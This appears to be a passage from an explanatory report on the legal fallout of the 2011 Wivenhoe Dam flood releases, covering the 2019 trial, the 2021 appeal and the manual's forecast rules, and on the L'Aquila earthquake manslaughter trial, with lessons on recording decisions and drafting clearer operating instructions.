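The engineers worked from an 86-page manual that they had helped to write. It listed their objectives in order: keep the dam from failing, protect urban areas, limit disruption to rural life, and finish with the lake at its full supply level. (Protecting riverside plants and animals came last.) They pursued these through four strategies, which depended on how high they expected the lake to rise:

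| Strategy | Expected lake level | Main aim | Maximum flow (cubic metres a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | Below 68.5 m | Keep rural bridges open | 1,900 |
| W2 | 68.5 to 74 m | Move from protecting bridges to protecting urban areas | 3,500 |
| W3 | 68.5 to 74 m | Protect urban areas | 4,000 |
| W4 | Above 74 m | Save the dam | No limit |

An earlier version of the manual based the strategy on the level the lake had already reached. The 2009 revision told engineers to predict the level using the "best forecast rainfall". It mentioned rainfall forecasts 12 times and acknowledged that they were uncertain.

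The lake and the forecasts then changed as follows:

| Date in 2011 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 January | With the lake at 67.1 m, the engineer on duty ends the previous flood operation, and releases stop |
| 3 to 5 January | Forecasts of rain grow steadily worse, and significant rain falls on 5 January |
| 6 January | The engineers declare a new flood event |
| 7 January | Releases resume in the afternoon, after water from other rivers has submerged one bridge |
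| 8 January | The lake passes 68.5 m by 08:00, but the engineers keep releases low enough to leave the remaining bridges open |
| 9 to 11 January | Between 350 and 400 mm of rain falls above the dam |
| 11 January | Water enters the lake at more than 10,000 cubic metres a second. The engineers open the gates further to save the dam, and the lake peaks at 74.97 m |
| 12 January | The river peaks at Moggill, on the edge of Brisbane, with 39% to 51% of the flow coming from the dam |

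### The trial judgment of 2019

In *Rodriguez & Sons Pty Ltd v Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority* (2019), Justice Beech-Jones of the Supreme Court of New South Wales found all three defendants liable for negligence. He found that the dam's engineers had based their water releases on "rain on the ground", meaning rain that had already fallen. They planned no more than 12 to 15 hours ahead. In effect, they assumed that no more rain would fall above the dam and that the rivers below it would soon have room for the water they still had to release.

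The defendants argued that rainfall forecasts were too unreliable to base releases on, and that the engineers had used them for "situational awareness". The judge concluded that the engineers had in substance ignored them. He thought the manual had largely settled the argument about reliability, because it required the use of forecasts while acknowledging their limits. Evidence from other dams did not help the defendants either, because it showed that whether to use forecasts is usually set by each dam's manual and depends on things such as the size of the lake and how fast its rivers rise.

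The judge held that a competent engineer had to use the four-day forecast, with allowance for its uncertainty. The one-day forecast was the most accurate but gave too little time to manage such a large catchment, and a competent engineer could reasonably have rejected the eight-day forecast as unreliable. The judge required a more reliable forecast for releasing water from below the full supply level, because a mistake there would be more serious. An engineer had to be almost certain that rain would replace the water, so the judge limited such releases to the volume expected from the one-day forecast.

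The plaintiff relied on Ronald Christensen, an American civil engineer, to show what the dam's engineers should have done. Christensen simulated ten other ways of running the dam. The defendants cross-examined him for 22 days, partly on whether he had benefited from hindsight. The judge accepted three of the simulations. From a separate model of the flood and other evidence, he concluded that the shop would have stayed dry under the one that started earliest, on 2 January.

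The judge also recognised that the engineers had been exhausted and under great stress. But the Supreme Court of New South Wales' *Judgment Summary* (2019) calls their errors "systemic failures" to apply their own manual, rather than reasonable mistakes made under pressure. The judge later held Seqwater responsible for 50% of the damages, SunWater for 30% and the State for 20%.

### The appeal of 2021

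SunWater and the State settled before the appeal hearing. A judge approved the settlement on 4 May 2021, according to Maurice Blackburn, the plaintiff's solicitors. *Wivenhoe Dam (Australia, 2011)*, a case study for dam engineers, puts the amount at A$440 million. Only Seqwater's liability remained in dispute, and on 8 September 2021 three appeal judges decided in its favour. They disagreed with the trial judge on some points but not on the basic duty to consider forecasts:

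| Question | Trial, 2019 | Appeal, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| What was the test for negligence? | What a reasonably competent flood engineer would have done | Whether no such authority could properly have considered the conduct reasonable |
| Did the engineers have to consider forecast rain? | Yes | Yes, but the weight it deserved was a matter for their judgement |
| Did they have to predict the lake's level as if they would release no water? | Yes | No |
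| Did they have to release water from below the full supply level if necessary? | Yes, within the one-day limit | No, although the manual allowed it |
| Was it negligent to stop on 2 January? | Yes | No |

The first difference comes from section 36 of Queensland's Civil Liability Act 2003, which makes it harder to sue public authorities. The trial judge thought the section did not apply, partly because the employers were being held liable for the negligence of their engineers, who were not themselves public authorities. The appeal judges held that the section protected Seqwater, because Seqwater could carry out its public functions only through people such as these engineers.

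Suppose the riverside town's officials did not evacuate at a forecast of 7.5%, and a flood came. Under the ordinary test, residents would have to show that a reasonably careful official would have evacuated, while under Queensland's test they would have to show that no authority could properly have thought it reasonable to stay. The officials could then cite the town's sensitivity analysis as evidence, since staying was the better choice in 10 of its 27 settings.

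The courts also disagreed about whether engineers had to ignore planned releases when predicting the lake's level. For example, if the lake is at 68.1 metres, forecast rain might raise it to 69.2 metres with the gates shut but only to 68.4 metres with the planned releases. If engineers must ignore the releases, the predicted level is above 68.5 metres, so they have to move beyond strategy W1 and may have to submerge the bridges. If they may count the releases, they can stay with W1. The trial judge's findings of negligence from 6 to 9 January depended on ignoring releases, but the New South Wales Court of Appeal found nothing in the manual that required engineers to do so.

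The court also found that the lake had practically returned to its full supply level on 2 January, and that forecasts that day did not predict significant rain. Ending the operation was therefore not negligent, and the simulation that began that day could no longer support the claim. Any fault on 10 January involved too little water to affect the flooding.

More generally, the appeal judges wrote that it was not enough for the plaintiff to show that the simulated operations were reasonable. The plaintiff had to show that no reasonably competent engineer in the same circumstances could have acted otherwise. This would make it hard to prove negligence just by running a newer model on an old emergency and finding a better plan.

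The plaintiff then asked the High Court, Australia's highest court, for permission to appeal, but the challenge failed, so the ruling for Seqwater stands. The reversal did not clear the other two defendants, who had already settled, or establish that engineers may ignore forecasts.

### Is departing from the manual a breach?

Both courts held that departing from the manual is not in itself a breach. The trial judge held that a competent engineer had to follow the manual, but that someone who acted in good faith on a reasonable misreading of it might not be negligent. He found no reasonable misreading here. The appeal judges applied the more protective test and went further, holding that even if the engineers had departed from the manual, this alone would not have made Seqwater liable.

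Following a manual does not guarantee legal protection either. Queensland law at the time protected a dam owner who followed the manual's procedures only if the owner acted honestly and without negligence. An agency with a written trigger should therefore expect questions both when its staff override the trigger and when they follow it despite clear evidence of a fault.

A breach of procedure does not by itself show that the result was bad. According to the case study, a separate public inquiry, the Queensland Floods Commission of Inquiry, concluded that the engineers had breached the manual on 8 and 9 January. Its own consultant nevertheless judged that the dam had reduced the flood about as well as it could have. Another study estimated that the two dams on the river system had lowered flood depths in Brisbane by 1.5 to 3 metres. The plaintiff, however, claimed that better releases would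 have lowered them further.

The commission also found that Seqwater's official flood report reconstructed which strategies should have applied and did not accurately reflect the engineers' thinking at the time. The report dated the move from W1 to W3 to 08:00 on 8 January, but the commission found that the engineers had not considered leaving W1 until the following afternoon. The commission referred the matter to the state's misconduct investigators, who cleared the engineers in 2012. At the trial years later, one engineer accepted that he could not remember how he had interpreted the manual during the flood. If the engineers had recorded their strategy and the reason for it during each shift, much of this would have been clear at the time.

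### What the L'Aquila trial was about

After an earthquake struck L'Aquila, Italy, on 6 April 2009, prosecutors accused six scientists and engineers and one government official of assessing the risk carelessly at a meeting on 31 March and giving residents false reassurance. The prosecutors argued that this reassurance led some residents to stay indoors on the night of the earthquake when they would otherwise have gone outside. They accepted that nobody could have predicted the earthquake, although many accounts say that the scientists were tried for failing to do so.

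The official was Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of the civil protection department, who had reassured journalists before the meeting. The experts were more cautious at the meeting. Enzo Boschi, head of the national geophysics institute, said that a repeat of the city's great earthquake of 1703 was unlikely in the short term but that he could not rule it out. However, the experts published no statement correcting De Bernardinis, and nobody completed the minutes until after the earthquake.

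On 22 October 2012, the trial judge convicted all seven of manslaughter over 29 deaths and sentenced each to six years in prison. He faulted them for analyzing the risk superficially and for reassuring the public, and wrote that he was not punishing them for failing to predict the earthquake.

An appeal court acquitted the six scientists and engineers on 10 November 2014. It judged their assessment by the scientific knowledge of the time and held De Bernardinis responsible for the false reassurance. It upheld his conviction for only some of the deaths and reduced his sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's highest criminal court confirmed the acquittals and the reduced conviction on 20 November 2015.

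The international commission on L'Aquila had recommended separating hazard advice from decisions, and the final result is consistent with that. But the scientists still spent about two years appealing against prison sentences, partly because an official had described their views to the public before they met. An expert panel can reduce this risk by publishing its own short statement, with a probability if it has one, before anyone else summarises its advice.

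### Who answers for a group?

The Italian trial judge held all seven people responsible for the assessment and the message that reached the public, but the appeal judges separated the experts' conclusions from what De Bernardinis had said.

The Wivenhoe engineers' work as a group both helped and hurt Seqwater's defence. Seqwater's two engineers had followed the strategy set by the senior engineer, who worked for SunWater. Barry Nilsson's *Water authority levels a dam good defence* (2021), a law firm's note on the appeal, explains that agreement among four trained and experienced engineers counted against a finding that their conduct was wholly unreasonable. Seqwater also argued that the trial judge had been wrong to hold it responsible for damage caused by a series of separate errors on different shifts. The appeal judges rejected this argument because the engineers had acted together in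 a single course of conduct. If there had been negligence, each engineer would have been liable for all of it, whoever was on duty.

The agreement may be weaker evidence of good judgement than it appears, because four engineers who follow one senior colleague do not provide four independent opinions. Officials who had all seen the same software recommendation before discussing it would not provide independent opinions either. An agency should therefore record who proposed an action, who checked the forecast independently and who disagreed.

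### Writing down what the forecast is for

Much of the Wivenhoe litigation might have been unnecessary if the manual had been clearer. It required the "best" forecast without naming one, so the court had to choose between forecasts of one, four and eight days. It also did not state whether predictions of the lake's level should include planned releases. The case study also describes a conflict between the manual's flowchart and its text. By the morning of 8 January, releases had reached 940 cubic metres a second. The text for strategy W2 would have required the engineers to cut releases below the rivers' natural peaks at two places downstream (530 and 770 cubic metres a second), even though the lake was rising. The flowchart did not include this condition.

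The manual also did not clearly separate its prescriptive and advisory uses of forecasts. As the trial judge read it, the predicted lake level determined the strategy, but engineers had some freedom to choose the release rate within that strategy. A clearer instruction might have read: "Every 12 hours, predict the lake's highest level from the four-day forecast and planned releases. If it exceeds 68.5 metres, stop giving priority to the bridges. The senior engineer may depart from this rule, but must record the reason at the time."

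Such a rule could still cause a needless release if the forecast rain did not arrive, so engineers would have to test it on past and simulated storms. They should also test its wording. The case study recommends exercises in which operators apply a manual to simulated floods. If duty officers given the same forecast chose different strategies, the agency would have to rewrite the instruction before the next wet season.
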